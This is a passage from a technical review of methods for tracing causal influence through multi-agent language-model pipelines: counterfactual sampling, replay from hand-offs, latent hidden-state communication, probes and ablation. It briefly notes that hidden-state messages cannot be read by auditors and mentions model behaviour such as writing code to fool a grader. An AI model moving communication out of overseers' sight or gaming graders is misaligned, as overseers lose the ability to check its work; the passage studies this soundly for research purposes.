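Chatzi and colleagues changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in the opening sentence of a story and had the model continue from there. With fresh random draws, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original draws reused, the next sentence matched the original word for word, but the one after it began to differ, and the new story had a reunion with a lost love where the original had a vanished treasure. They also took answers to 2,000 questions from real users, replaced one token in each, and let the model continue. For both 8-billion-parameter models they tested, the continuations were closer to the originals with reused draws than with fresh ones.

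Sharing draws does not change the average difference between two versions, but it can change how often one beats the other. With success rates of 60 and 46 percent and independent draws, the better version succeeds where the other fails in 32 percent of pairs, and the reverse happens in 18 percent. With the tightest possible coupling, the figures are 14 percent and zero. The difference is 14 points in both cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shows that sharing draws can also change the ranking of three or more models when judges compare their answers in pairs.

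### What one recorded run would have produced

Repeated runs can show how often stage three writes a cache when given a different idea. We can also ask what one particular run would have produced with that idea and the same random draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, call this a counterfactual and distinguish it from the effect of an intervention. Finding it requires a model of how the random draws affected the run.

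The Gumbel-max method provides one. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the software draws a separate $u_v$ between 0 and 1, converts it to noise, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\arg\max_v\,\big[\ln p_v + g_v\big], \qquad g_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v).$$

This picks each token with exactly its probability $p_v$, as does the simpler method of adding up probabilities until the total passes a single $u$. But the two methods can give different answers about what would have happened.

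Suppose the next token is "cores", "cache" or "batch", with probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. With the simpler method and $u = 0.65$, the software picks "cache", which covers the range from 0.30 to 0.70. An edit to the prompt then changes the probabilities to 0.10, 0.52 and 0.38. Now "cache" covers 0.10 to 0.62, so the same $u$ gives "batch", even though the probability of "cache" grew by a larger factor (1.30, compared with 1.27). With Gumbel-max, a run that had picked "cache" would pick it again, because the total for "cache" rises more than the total for either other token. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability.

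Both methods give the same probabilities before and after the edit, so no number of reruns can show which counterfactual is right. Gumbel-max counterfactuals therefore depend on an added assumption about the sampling mechanism. A developer can make the assumption true by sampling with Gumbel noise and saving the random number generator's states. For an old log, Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values that would have produced the recorded text, so that each recorded token has the highest sum of log-probability and noise. This requires the model's token probabilities.

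The stability guarantee can fail under the common practice of sampling only from the most likely tokens. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that assuming stability may not be desirable in every application.

Keeping the same token can also change the meaning. Suppose stage two picks an idea by number and answered "2" when idea 2 was caching. If the researcher reorders the list so that idea 2 is the database, reusing the noise favours "2" and therefore the database. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) avoid this by first assigning each action a meaning, such as "avoids repeated work". They infer what the observed meaning implies about the new situation, then give more weight to actions that fit. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, this method kept the meaning more consistent than token-level counterfactuals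 did. The method needs only samples from the model, but the result depends on how the researcher defines the meanings.

### Dividing one effect among agents and their environment

A change to one decision may affect the outcome through later decisions and through the environment. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate these routes. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, an AI recommends treatments that a clinician can override. In one failed case, a different treatment at step 10 would have given the patient an 82 percent chance of success. The effect divides as follows:

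$$0.82 = 0.374 + 0.446.$$

The 0.374 is the gain if the AI and the clinician later act as they would have after the new treatment, but the patient's body does not respond to the treatment itself. The 0.446 is the loss from removing that bodily response in the fully changed case while keeping the later actions. If both parts are measured from the original case, they don't generally add up to the right total, for the same reason that restoring and removing an activation can have different effects.

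Triantafyllou and colleagues then take the part of the effect that passes through the agents' decisions and divide it between the agents. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments, the AI's and the clinician's separate effects did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95 percent. Shapley values remove the discrepancy because they are defined to sum to the joint effect.

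For a pipeline, though, the method may assign credit unhelpfully. In another experiment, a language model gave instructions to two actors in a grid world. The model changed an instruction in response to the intervention, but the method gave it no credit because only the actors could affect the environment directly. Similarly, if a researcher changed stage one's list, the method would give stage three all the credit that passes through later decisions and give the filter none. This is because stage three's changed program already reflects the filter's changed choice, and that choice affects the running time only through the program.

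The method also assumes noise monotonicity, a restriction on how random noise determines actions and states. The assumption is compatible with any observed probabilities, so it can't be tested with ordinary data. Aghzal and colleagues add that such methods need a known set of states and comparable runs, which open-ended agents don't provide.

### A procedure for the running example

Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, propose using interpretability methods to study how information flows between agents. They would measure individual agents, the interactions between them and the system as a whole. They would use activation patching and circuit discovery (a search for the group of components behind a behaviour) to identify causes, then check those causes with further interventions. A "mechanism card" would record the components,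 the evidence, a diagram of how information spreads, testable predictions and places to intervene.

One research agenda, which reports no experiments, gives the example of a discussion in which one agent copies another's harmful suggestion through a particular attention head. It describes tracing how representations propagate between agents, but when agents exchange only text, methods that examine a model's internals can only explain how each agent reads and writes that text. Replaying the run from its hand-offs can fill in the links between agents.

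For the running example, this takes four steps. The numbers are again invented.

The researcher first saves every prompt, intermediate output, sampling setting and test file, then checks the replay by rerunning each stage without changes. If they can fix the random draws, the output should match the original exactly. If they can't fix the draws, the original should look like a typical rerun.

**2. Replay from each hand-off.** The original script finished in 40 seconds, which counts as a success. The researcher makes 100 runs from each of the first three starting points below and repeats the timing of the original code.

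| Kept from the original run | Run again | Successes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Stages one, two and three | 50% | |
| The task and the list | Stages two and three | 58% | 8 points |
| The task, list and choice | Stage three | 90% | 32 points |
| The task, list, choice and code | The test | 100% | 10 points |

The gains add up, without double counting, to the 50-point difference between this result and the average. Each gain measures how much better a stage's output was than its usual output, so a stage that always produces the same excellent output would have no gain. The 32-point gain has a 95 percent interval of about 21 to 43 points, while the 8-point gain could easily be noise, so the choice of idea is the place to investigate.

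Other rules could select a different stage. Shah selects the latest step at which a redraw still has a significant effect, which would be stage three here because 90 successes in 100 is significantly below 100 percent. For failures, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) selects the earliest step at which an ideal correction would lead to success. This would often be stage one, because an ideal list could make many failed runs succeed. The table of gains shows how much each stage matters without requiring either rule.

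A failed run might succeed on a second attempt by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore pairs each correction with a placebo, to avoid counting recoveries that would have happened anyway as evidence for the diagnosis. In this pipeline, rerunning stage two on the unchanged list serves the same purpose.

**3. The researcher patches only where the outcome changes.** The researcher edits the rejected ideas one at a time to find what affects stage two's choice. Suppose the several-cores idea mentions high memory use, and stage two chooses several cores much more often when that phrase is replaced with a neutral one of equal token length. The two versions of the list then serve as the clean and corrupted prompts for patching stage two. Patching can show which tokens and layers carry the memory warning's influence on the choice. Patching stage three is worthwhile only if it is still unclear whether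 that stage follows the chosen sentence or the script.

**4. Test the joined account with a new text edit.** The account so far is that a memory warning puts stage two off an idea, and that stage three follows whatever stage two chooses. If so, adding a memory warning to the *caching* idea should make stage two choose it less often. A harmless remark of the same length should have little effect. Suppose that, in runs of stage two alone, the warning lowers the rate of choosing caching from 90 to 30 percent. If other ideas still lead to a cache 40 percent of the time, the share of programs with a cache should fall from

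$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.94 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58.$$

The researcher then runs the whole pipeline without any patches. With 100 runs per version, the measured fall should be within about 11 points of the predicted 36. A much smaller fall could mean that the new choices lead to a cache more often than expected, or that information reaches stage three by a hidden route. If the new warning doesn't change stage two's choice, the explanation of that choice is wrong or too narrow, even if the patch results seemed convincing.

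### When one stage runs on a closed model

If stage two runs on a closed model, the researcher can still read its prompt and output, edit the list and rerun the stage. With eight ideas to choose from, a few hundred runs give a reasonable estimate of $p(c \mid t, i)$, the probability of each choice given the task and list. The researcher can still calculate how an earlier change affects the final result, because the sum over choices requires only these probabilities. The researcher can also still use the replay table and the final text edit.

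If stage two is closed, the researcher cannot explain how it reached its choice. Patching stages one and three doesn't help, because neither stage compares the eight ideas. If stage three is closed instead, the researcher cannot tell whether it relied on the idea or the script when both favoured caching.

Exact replay may also be impossible. Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random sampling, because the calculations depend slightly on which other requests the server processes at the same time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore require exact replay only for claims about what one particular run would have done. For claims about average effects, they require only that restored and original conditions produce the same distribution of outcomes. For a closed stage, the researcher will usually be limited to claims about average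 effects, and should check for changes in the hosted model by alternating edited and unedited runs.

A researcher can also run stage two's prompt through an open model instead of the closed one. If the open model makes similar choices on many lists, patching it may suggest which phrases matter. The two models may still compute their choices differently, so the researcher also has to edit those phrases and check whether the closed model's choice changes.

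## Pipelines that pass hidden states instead of text

If every stage runs on an open model, the stages don't have to pass text to each other. Some systems instead copy activations from one model call into the next, a technique usually called latent communication. The intermediate output is then a set of vectors that the receiving stage uses directly in its computation.

### Passing one activation

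Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, pass a single vector between models. Suppose stage two has read the script and the eight ideas, and $a$ is its residual stream vector at the last prompt token after layer $k$. Stage three processes the script through layer $j$, where its last prompt token has the vector $b$. The software replaces $b$ with $a$, $a+b$ or the average of the two, and stage three continues from layer $j+1$. This is activation patching between two stages, used to send information rather than to explain a model. The method used less than a quarter of the computation of a text exchange because stage two doesn't generate any text.

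In one test, model A receives "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and model B must name the country Alice is in. In another, A receives stock market news and B picks a company. Both models are copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

| What B receives | Country game | Investment game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from A | 2.0% | 54.3% |
| A text message | 77.0% | 85.7% |
| A's activation in place of its own | 83.0% | 95.7% |
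| Both prompts | 86.0% | 100.0% |

Given the rise from 2 to 83 percent, the vector almost certainly carried Alice's location. Its lead over text is less certain, because with 100 questions, the 6-point difference in the country game has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Ramesh and Li's published intervals are only a few tenths of a point wide, so they can't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Ramesh and Li also chose layer 26 for both models after trying 900 pairs of layers on these same games, which probably inflates the result.

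They then passed activations from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion-parameter one on seven reasoning benchmarks, giving both models the same question. The method beat a text debate on five benchmarks, tied on one, and lost on grade-school mathematics, where it scored 64 percent against the debate's 75. The paper's headline gain of 27 percent is a relative increase, from 37 to 47 percent on formal logic. Some baselines are suspiciously low. The smaller model alone scored 0 percent on professional law, where guessing among four options would give about 25, so many replies probably lacked a valid answer. Swapping in an activation might therefore help partly by changing how the model formats its reply.

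### Adding back what sampling removed

Tang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory*, try to recover the alternatives that are lost when one model passes only text to another. In their example, a model working out $20 \times 4 + 6 - 3$ has written "8" and assigns a probability of 0.69 to "6" and 0.30 to "3" as the next digit. It samples "6", so the receiving model reads 86, with no sign that the first model could easily have written the correct answer, 83.

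Their method sends the text along with a record of how the sender's state changed as it wrote. If $h^\ell_{A,i}$ is the sender's vector at layer $\ell$ for token $i$, the state delta is

$$s^\ell_i = h^\ell_{A,i} - h^\ell_{A,i-1}.$$

When the receiver reads token $i$, the software adds $s^\ell_i$ to the receiver's own vector at layer $\ell$. It changes only one to three layers, because altering every layer reduced accuracy sharply. Subtracting the previous state is meant to remove what the sender's own prompt contributed. Raw vectors did worse than deltas in all eight comparisons, and sometimes worse than text alone.

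Across three models and several kinds of task, the deltas beat plain text in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Many gains were about one point. The largest relative gain over the best competing method was 17.3 percent, from 32.7 to 38.3 percent on multi-step reasoning questions.

It is still unclear whether the gains come from recovering alternatives. Tang and colleagues also tested CIPHER, an earlier method that sends the average of all possible tokens' embeddings, weighted by each token's probability. CIPHER explicitly preserves the alternatives, yet it did worse than plain text in 17 of the 24 comparisons. A useful control would keep the text but add the deltas from a different message.

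### What has to match

Different models can encode information differently, so the simplest approach is to use copies of one model. The sender's hidden states should also come from a layer whose output the receiver can use at the point where it is injected. Tang and colleagues therefore require the sender and receiver to share a base model, and they inject each delta at the layer it came from.

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Yang and colleagues describe LatentMAS, a system in which agents pass on their whole cache of key and value vectors. This also requires the agents to be copies of one model. Instead of writing its thoughts as tokens, an agent feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input for a set number of steps, using a matrix to convert each state into the format of an input. The next agent then receives the resulting cache.

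That conversion can fail even within one model. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the matrix is almost the identity for Qwen3-4B, which uses the same token vectors for input and output. Qwen3-8B uses separate vectors, and the matrix reproduces its input vectors poorly. Removing the matrix raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 64.2 to 81.5 percent. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports no significant loss on any of three benchmarks when the identity replaces the matrix.

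Hidden states are harder to pass between different models than between copies of the same model. Ramesh and Li used two Llama models whose vectors have 3,072 and 4,096 numbers. The simplest version of their method replaces the last 3,072 numbers of the longer vector with the shorter vector, although the same position may not mean the same thing in both models. They also trained a matrix on 3,072 web sentences to translate between the two. It raised accuracy on professional law from 30 to 45 percent but lowered it on psychology from 85 to 70. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, call alignment between different models the central challenge, one that most work on passing caches avoids by using copies of the same model. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies systems that train a separate link to translate between models while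 both models stay fixed.

### Patches, gradients and an unreadable message

Passing hidden states makes it easier to trace how one stage influences the next. A researcher can patch the message, replacing all of it or only certain layers and tokens, and observe the effect on stage three.

Gradients can cross the hand-off too. Let $M$ be the message, $h$ an activation in stage two, and $m$ the log probability that stage three's next token is "cache". Then

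$$\nabla_h m = \left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_M m.$$

The first factor is usually nonzero here, unlike with sampled text, so one backward pass can estimate how every activation in stage two affects stage three's choice. The gradient still can't start from the measured running time, because stage three samples its code. If a system also sends text, as Tang and colleagues' system does, the gradient misses any influence that passes through the text.

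When stages pass hidden states, nobody can read the message. An auditor can no longer search stage three's prompt to check whether it received the caching idea, or add "on disk" to a sentence to test that detail. To replace a message, the auditor has to take one from another run. In LatentMAS, each agent also receives the prompts and hidden states of all earlier agents, so the seven rejected ideas would reach stage three directly.

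### What a probe finds in the messages

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, analyses a four-agent system on mathematics, science questions and code generation. Linear classifiers could identify the task almost perfectly from the hidden states, and could also identify the role of the agent that produced them. The hidden states effectively used only a small fraction of the representation space, and their information was largely the same across agents.

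The task and role are in the agents' prompts, so finding them in the activations shows little about collaboration. Correctness is more interesting because no prompt contains it. Its signal peaked in the middle layers, but it was equally present in a single agent working alone. The paper concludes that the signal comes from the base model, not from the agents' exchange. The unused space is weaker evidence, since a message can matter a great deal while varying in only a few directions.

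Yang and colleagues trained probes to predict the subject of science questions from LatentMAS's hidden states. For the first agent on Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 47.1 at predicting the narrow subfield from the first hidden state, but 22.6 when given the first 20 states together. In a text-based version, the score rose from 43.7 to 62.1. They conclude that fine-grained information fades as latent steps accumulate, but the first 20 states include the first one, so together they can't contain less information. The drop means that the probe learned less well when it had 20 times as many numbers per question and no additional questions to learn from. Later latent states probably add little information about the subfield, whereas later states in the text-based version add a lot.

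### Replacing the message with one from another example

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tests whether the receiver uses a message by swapping the message and keeping everything else about the receiver fixed. The paper compares four settings, shown here for the running example.

| Setting | What stage three receives besides the script |
|---|---|
| No message | Nothing |
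| Other-example message | Hidden states that stage two produced for a different script |
| Self-generated message | Hidden states that stage three's own model produced, with the same amount of computation |
| Current-example message | Hidden states that stage two produced for this script |

They define five measurements:

- Positive signalling is the information in the message about the sender, in this case whether the sender's own answer was correct.
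- Positive listening is the change in the receiver's predicted probabilities between the current message and none.
- Causal influence of communication is the same kind of change between the current message and one from another example.
- Content-attributable gain is the accuracy with the current message minus the accuracy with one from another example.
- The self-substitution gap is the accuracy with the current message minus the accuracy with a self-generated one.

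The other-example message has the usual form and roughly the usual length, and the receiver spends the usual computation on it, but it concerns the wrong problem. Any change it causes relative to no message is therefore an effect of having a message at all. What changes when the right message takes its place depends on the content. If $U$ is accuracy, the two parts add up exactly:

$$U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{other}}).$$

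Zhang and Emu applied this to LatentMAS on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-C) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The figures are percentage points.

| Benchmark and model | Total effect | Effect of presence | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-C, Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
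| ARC-C, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the total is near zero because two larger effects in opposite directions nearly cancel, and both of their intervals exclude zero. In the last row, most of the gain remains when the message is about a different problem. The samples are small, at 40 to 100 questions per row, and the ARC-C intervals all include zero. Zhang and Emu report no values for positive signalling. Large shifts in the receiver's first-token probabilities, a sign of listening, did not predict higher accuracy.

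In the last row, the self-substitution gap is +10 points, which Zhang and Emu take as evidence that a separate agent can add value. The total effect is also +10, so the self-generated message did no better than no message. A message about the wrong problem gained 8 points, so little of what the separate agent supplied seems to have been specific to the problem.

### When the receiver needs the message

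*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a similar test with 500 questions per setting and several random seeds. In one part, the sender reads four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver must say which name goes with a given word. With the correct cache, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly. With a cache from an equally well-formed but irrelevant list, it scored 23 to 25 percent, about chance.

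With a cache from another question, accuracy fell further, to about 11 percent, because the receiver often gave the answer that fitted the other question's list. Subtracting that score therefore counts the harm caused by the wrong message as a benefit of the right one. The content effect is 89 points when measured this way and 76 points when measured against the irrelevant list. Zhang and Emu's content effects have the same ambiguity, which matters most where the wrong message lowered accuracy.

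Cheng and colleagues found that replacing the cache with one from another question changed the Qwen3 models' accuracy by at most 1.5 points on GSM8K and ARC-C, where the receiver can solve the problem alone. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, they measured a content effect of 1.5 points, while Zhang and Emu measured 5.2. The settings differed, but Cheng and colleagues' estimate is based on far more runs.

The other replacements show why the choice of control matters. On medical questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while a mismatched cache lowered it by 0.4. With random numbers of the same mean and spread, the receiver answered no questions correctly. The receiver merely needed a normal cache, but someone who used only zeros or noise would have concluded that the content was essential.

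Even when a task requires the message, a system may not benefit from it. Cheng and colleagues gave the made-up names test to two other systems. One, which sends 11 of 36 layers, gained about 9 points from having the right message. The other, which translates between different models, showed no detectable gain.

The final agent in LatentMAS receives the earlier agents' instructions as well as hidden states. The instructions could help by themselves, so Yang and colleagues add a control for them. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

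| What the final agent receives | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Also the earlier agents' prompts | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Prompts and hidden states | 72.9% | 64.2% |
| Text messages in the same pipeline | 80.6% | 83.0% |

The prompts account for the improvement over a single agent, and adding the hidden states lowers accuracy, mostly on code. A reader who saw LatentMAS compared only with a single agent could attribute the gain from the prompts to the hidden states.

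### Using the same controls with text

Most of these controls don't require activations. In the running example, suppose stage three succeeds 44 percent of the time with no idea, 50 percent with an idea that stage two chose for another script, 57 percent with an idea that stage three's own model writes first, and 60 percent with the usual idea. The usual idea then adds 16 points over no idea, of which 6 come from having any suggestion and 10 from its fit to the script. Having separate stages propose and choose the idea adds only 3 points over letting stage three's model write its own.

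The prompts-only control can also be used with pipelines that pass hidden states. The researcher gives stage three the instructions that stages one and two received, without their outputs. If that alone raises the success rate, the instruction "suggest ways to make this script faster" may account for some of the improvement credited to the ideas.

The wording around the message can affect the result in either kind of pipeline. One solver prompt in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* says that latent information is provided and instructs the model to ignore it if it is unhelpful. If a researcher removes the message but keeps such a sentence, the comparison also measures the effect of mentioning information that the model never receives. An instruction to ignore unhelpful material may also make a mismatched message seem less harmful than it would without the instruction.

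Zeros, random vectors and patches to selected layers have no real counterpart in text. But with text, the researcher can read each mismatched idea before using it, which is useful because ideas are often general. "Cache the parsed records" might suit the other script too, and the swap would then change nothing. Stage three could easily ignore an idea about a database that the script doesn't use. The best replacement comes from a similar script for which stage two produced a different idea, so that the replacement is plausible but not what stage two would produce for the script being tested.

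## What looking inside the models adds to ablation

Swapping an idea, rerunning a stage and editing a sentence can all be done without reading a model's activations. Methods that need activations are worth using only if they reveal something these experiments miss, or reveal the same thing with less computation.

### Where in a stage an influence acts

Ablation can identify which text influences a later stage, such as the memory warning that leads stage two to avoid using several cores. It doesn't show which layers or attention heads are involved in the warning's effect on that choice.

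Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, looked for this kind of location. They paired 129 two-option questions with statements suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all the questions correctly without the statements and 48.1 percent correctly with them. This comparison is already an ablation, and it shows that the statements lower accuracy. But 48.1 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the score alone doesn't show how the statements produce wrong answers.

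Inside the model, features that detect harm interacted with a feature linked to refusal, and together they lowered the weight certain attention heads gave the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. Goel and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, but ablation could not have found that feature. Kumarappan and Mujoo likewise used patching to find the layers where other models' wrong answers take effect.

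A pipeline developer may not need to know the location, because deleting the harmful statement restores accuracy to 100 percent, more than the internal repair does. The repair is more useful if the statement has to stay in the prompt.

### Whether a stage used an idea or would have had it anyway

In the earlier example, stage three writes a cache in every run that includes the sentence from stage two, and in 70 percent of runs without it. So about 30 of every 100 runs with the sentence would have had no cache without it. Ablation gives this number but doesn't identify which runs those are.

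Activations at the end of the prompt can't identify them either, because those activations are the same in all 100 runs of a script. At most, they could separate scripts on which stage three caches only with the sentence from scripts on which it would cache anyway. Rerunning each script without the sentence would also separate the two groups, so it is worth testing whether activations can predict the rerun's result.

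Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this kind of prediction on ordinary model responses, not pipelines. They judged an explanation by whether it helps predict the model's behavior on changed inputs. Their system, CHIVE, builds the test cases in four steps.

1. It samples 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study.
2. An investigator model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
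3. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. Each one edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

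In the evaluation, a predictor agent reads the transcript and one proposed edit, then gives the probability that the edit changes the behaviour. The measured outcomes serve as the correct answers. Some predictors can also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words.

Predictors given any of the three tools did no better than a predictor that saw only the transcript. This held for two target models and three predictor families, even after attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. The tools' outputs usually referred to both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. In stage three, a similar tool might output "repeated parsing" and "storing results" whether or not the code depended on stage two's sentence.

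The tools could only read activations, so the experiment provides little evidence about patching, which changes them. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive evidence.

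### Finding redundant sources

Removing passages together can reveal redundancy, but the experimenter has to guess which ones to combine. With 20 passages there are 190 pairs, and Lyu and colleagues' CAM had to search combinations of up to five features. Activations would help if they showed that stage three was using two passages at once.

No experiment described so far has used activations to find a redundant source that joint removal of text would miss. Aghzal and colleagues found their web agent's second source, its own history, by checking where else the element appeared in the prompt, which requires only the text. They say they could not tell from their data which input the agent had relied on for a given decision.

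Redundancy also occurs inside a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model recall a fact incorrectly usually requires changing many neurons, so switching off one path may have no visible effect. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so it may be possible to read several paths directly. However, the model had learned these facts in training, and nobody has yet shown that the same approach can separate two passages in a prompt.

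### Warning before an output is written

Ablation measures a result after a stage has produced it, so it can't predict problems with a particular output. Aghzal and colleagues' probe predicted them with an AUROC of 0.80, using activations from before the agent wrote anything.

How useful is that? Suppose the probe's scores for valid and invalid actions both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. The two averages are then

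$$\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.80) \approx 1.19$$

standard deviations apart. With a threshold that gives false alarms on 10 percent of valid actions, the probe catches $\Phi(1.19 - 1.28) \approx 46$ percent of invalid ones. At the study's error rate of 32.6 percent, 1,000 actions would produce about 151 correct warnings and 67 false ones, and 175 invalid actions would get no warning.

A simple program can detect this error much better by checking whether the action is on the list after the agent writes it and before it clicks anything. The early warning saves only the work of writing a short action. It would be more useful before a long experiment, or before an output whose faults are hard to check.

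A fair baseline for the probe is again a classifier that reads the prompt. Naagarajan and Streif's mixed results don't show which of the two would do better.

The warning also comes without a readable reason. Aghzal and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on ordinary text, to the action list. The features that best separated invalid from valid actions mostly promoted tokens unrelated to the errors.

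### Saving runs

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) lists efficiency as a problem for auditors with limited access to a model, because common methods repeatedly alter the input or ask another model to analyse the whole record. Activations could help narrow down what to test.

Suppose stage three's prompt has 40 passages. Generating 100 programs with each passage removed in turn, plus 100 from the full prompt, takes 4,100 runs. If a quick screen using token probabilities or gradients picks out five passages, measuring their effects takes only 600 runs.

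| Method | Cost of the screen, in equivalent runs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Test every passage | 0 | 4,100 |
| Score a finished program with each passage removed | 41 | 641 |
| Use gradients | About 4 | About 604 |

The table assumes that scoring a finished program takes about as much computation as writing it, and that a backward pass takes as much as two forward passes. Either screen saves about 85 percent, so most of the saving doesn't depend on access to activations. The much larger saving described earlier, from 16,000 patched runs to three passes, is relative to exact patching, which ablation doesn't need.

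Other black-box methods also reduce the computation needed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, estimates the influence of each unit of a model's written reasoning in a number of forward passes that grows only linearly with the number of units. Qian and colleagues narrow an agent's history to a few items before testing individual sentences.

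Models can also learn from earlier ablations. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change an answer, even though their training data contained no such hints. A developer who has run thousands of edits might therefore train a model on the results to predict the effects of some new edits, without reading any activations.

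### Investigators with access to activations

Activations gave investigators a much larger advantage in a different problem, working out what a model had been trained to do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as documents containing false facts about baking. These are individual models, not pipelines.

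The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts. For each of the first five token positions $j$, it averages the difference between their activations at the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big[h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\big].$$

Decoding this average into words produces terms related to the training material. Adding the average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it writes makes the text resemble that material.

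An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify the purpose of the training using a limited number of prompts to the models. With the activation results, it did more than twice as well as agents that could only send prompts at identifying the broad purpose, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Average grades on the paper's scale of 1 to 5 can differ by at most a factor of five, so the second ratio presumably compares how often the agents reached some level of accuracy.

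This is good evidence that activations can help an investigator discover something unknown. But the training had left a nearly constant shift in them, even on unrelated text. The paper suggests that overfitting may have caused the shift, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of it. A sentence in stage three's prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it leaves no trace in the activations on unrelated text.

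### Diagnosis from the recorded text

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used two agent benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline and AssistantBench, to compare attribution with a diagnosis based on the record of a run. A model acting as judge read each run's actions, tool calls and observations, without seeing the outcome, and marked violations of rules such as using tools correctly and keeping track of the current state.

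The attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. On an ordinary classification task, they gave stable rankings, with a correlation of 0.86, though stable rankings can still be wrong. On the agent benchmarks, the methods could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but they couldn't reliably identify which rule a particular failed run had broken. The judge's marks showed this for each run.

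Errors in tracking the state were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and the paper reports that they reduce the probability of success by 49 percent. These figures come from comparing runs without correcting the errors, so harder tasks might explain part of the association. *REFLECT*, by contrast, identifies a possible error, replays the run with a matching correction, and uses any change in the outcome to improve the diagnosis.

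Chaduvula and colleagues didn't examine activations, so their comparison can't show whether probes or patching would help. But it suggests that a fair baseline should have access to the full record. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) says another group reported gains of up to 76 percent in finding the source of failures when it used complete records instead of only the agents' outputs. Zheng and colleagues' probes did better than prompting the same small models, but prompting larger models worked at least as well as the probes.

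### The case for ablation, and the replies

Ablation measures the pipeline's result directly, whereas patching usually measures the next token, and someone still has to show that the token affects the running time. Ablation also works when a provider keeps its model closed, as in The AI Scientist. It doesn't require a theory about which directions in an activation represent caching, or whether they still represent it in a longer prompt.

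Even CHIVE uses ablation to determine its correct answers. If a tool's reading of the activations conflicted with the measured effect of an edit, the measurement would count as correct.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, make a related argument about whether language models have states like beliefs or intentions. They consider methods that match activations to such states too fragile, and want to ground interpretability in demanding tests of behaviour across different settings, while still using internal methods alongside them. The web agent's steering showed this fragility when it weakened after the format of the action list changed.

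Aghzal and colleagues argue in their position paper that behavioural tests show that an agent fails and when, but not what in its internal computation causes the failure. They add that these tests may miss rare failures, which monitoring the components behind a plan could catch before they affect behaviour.

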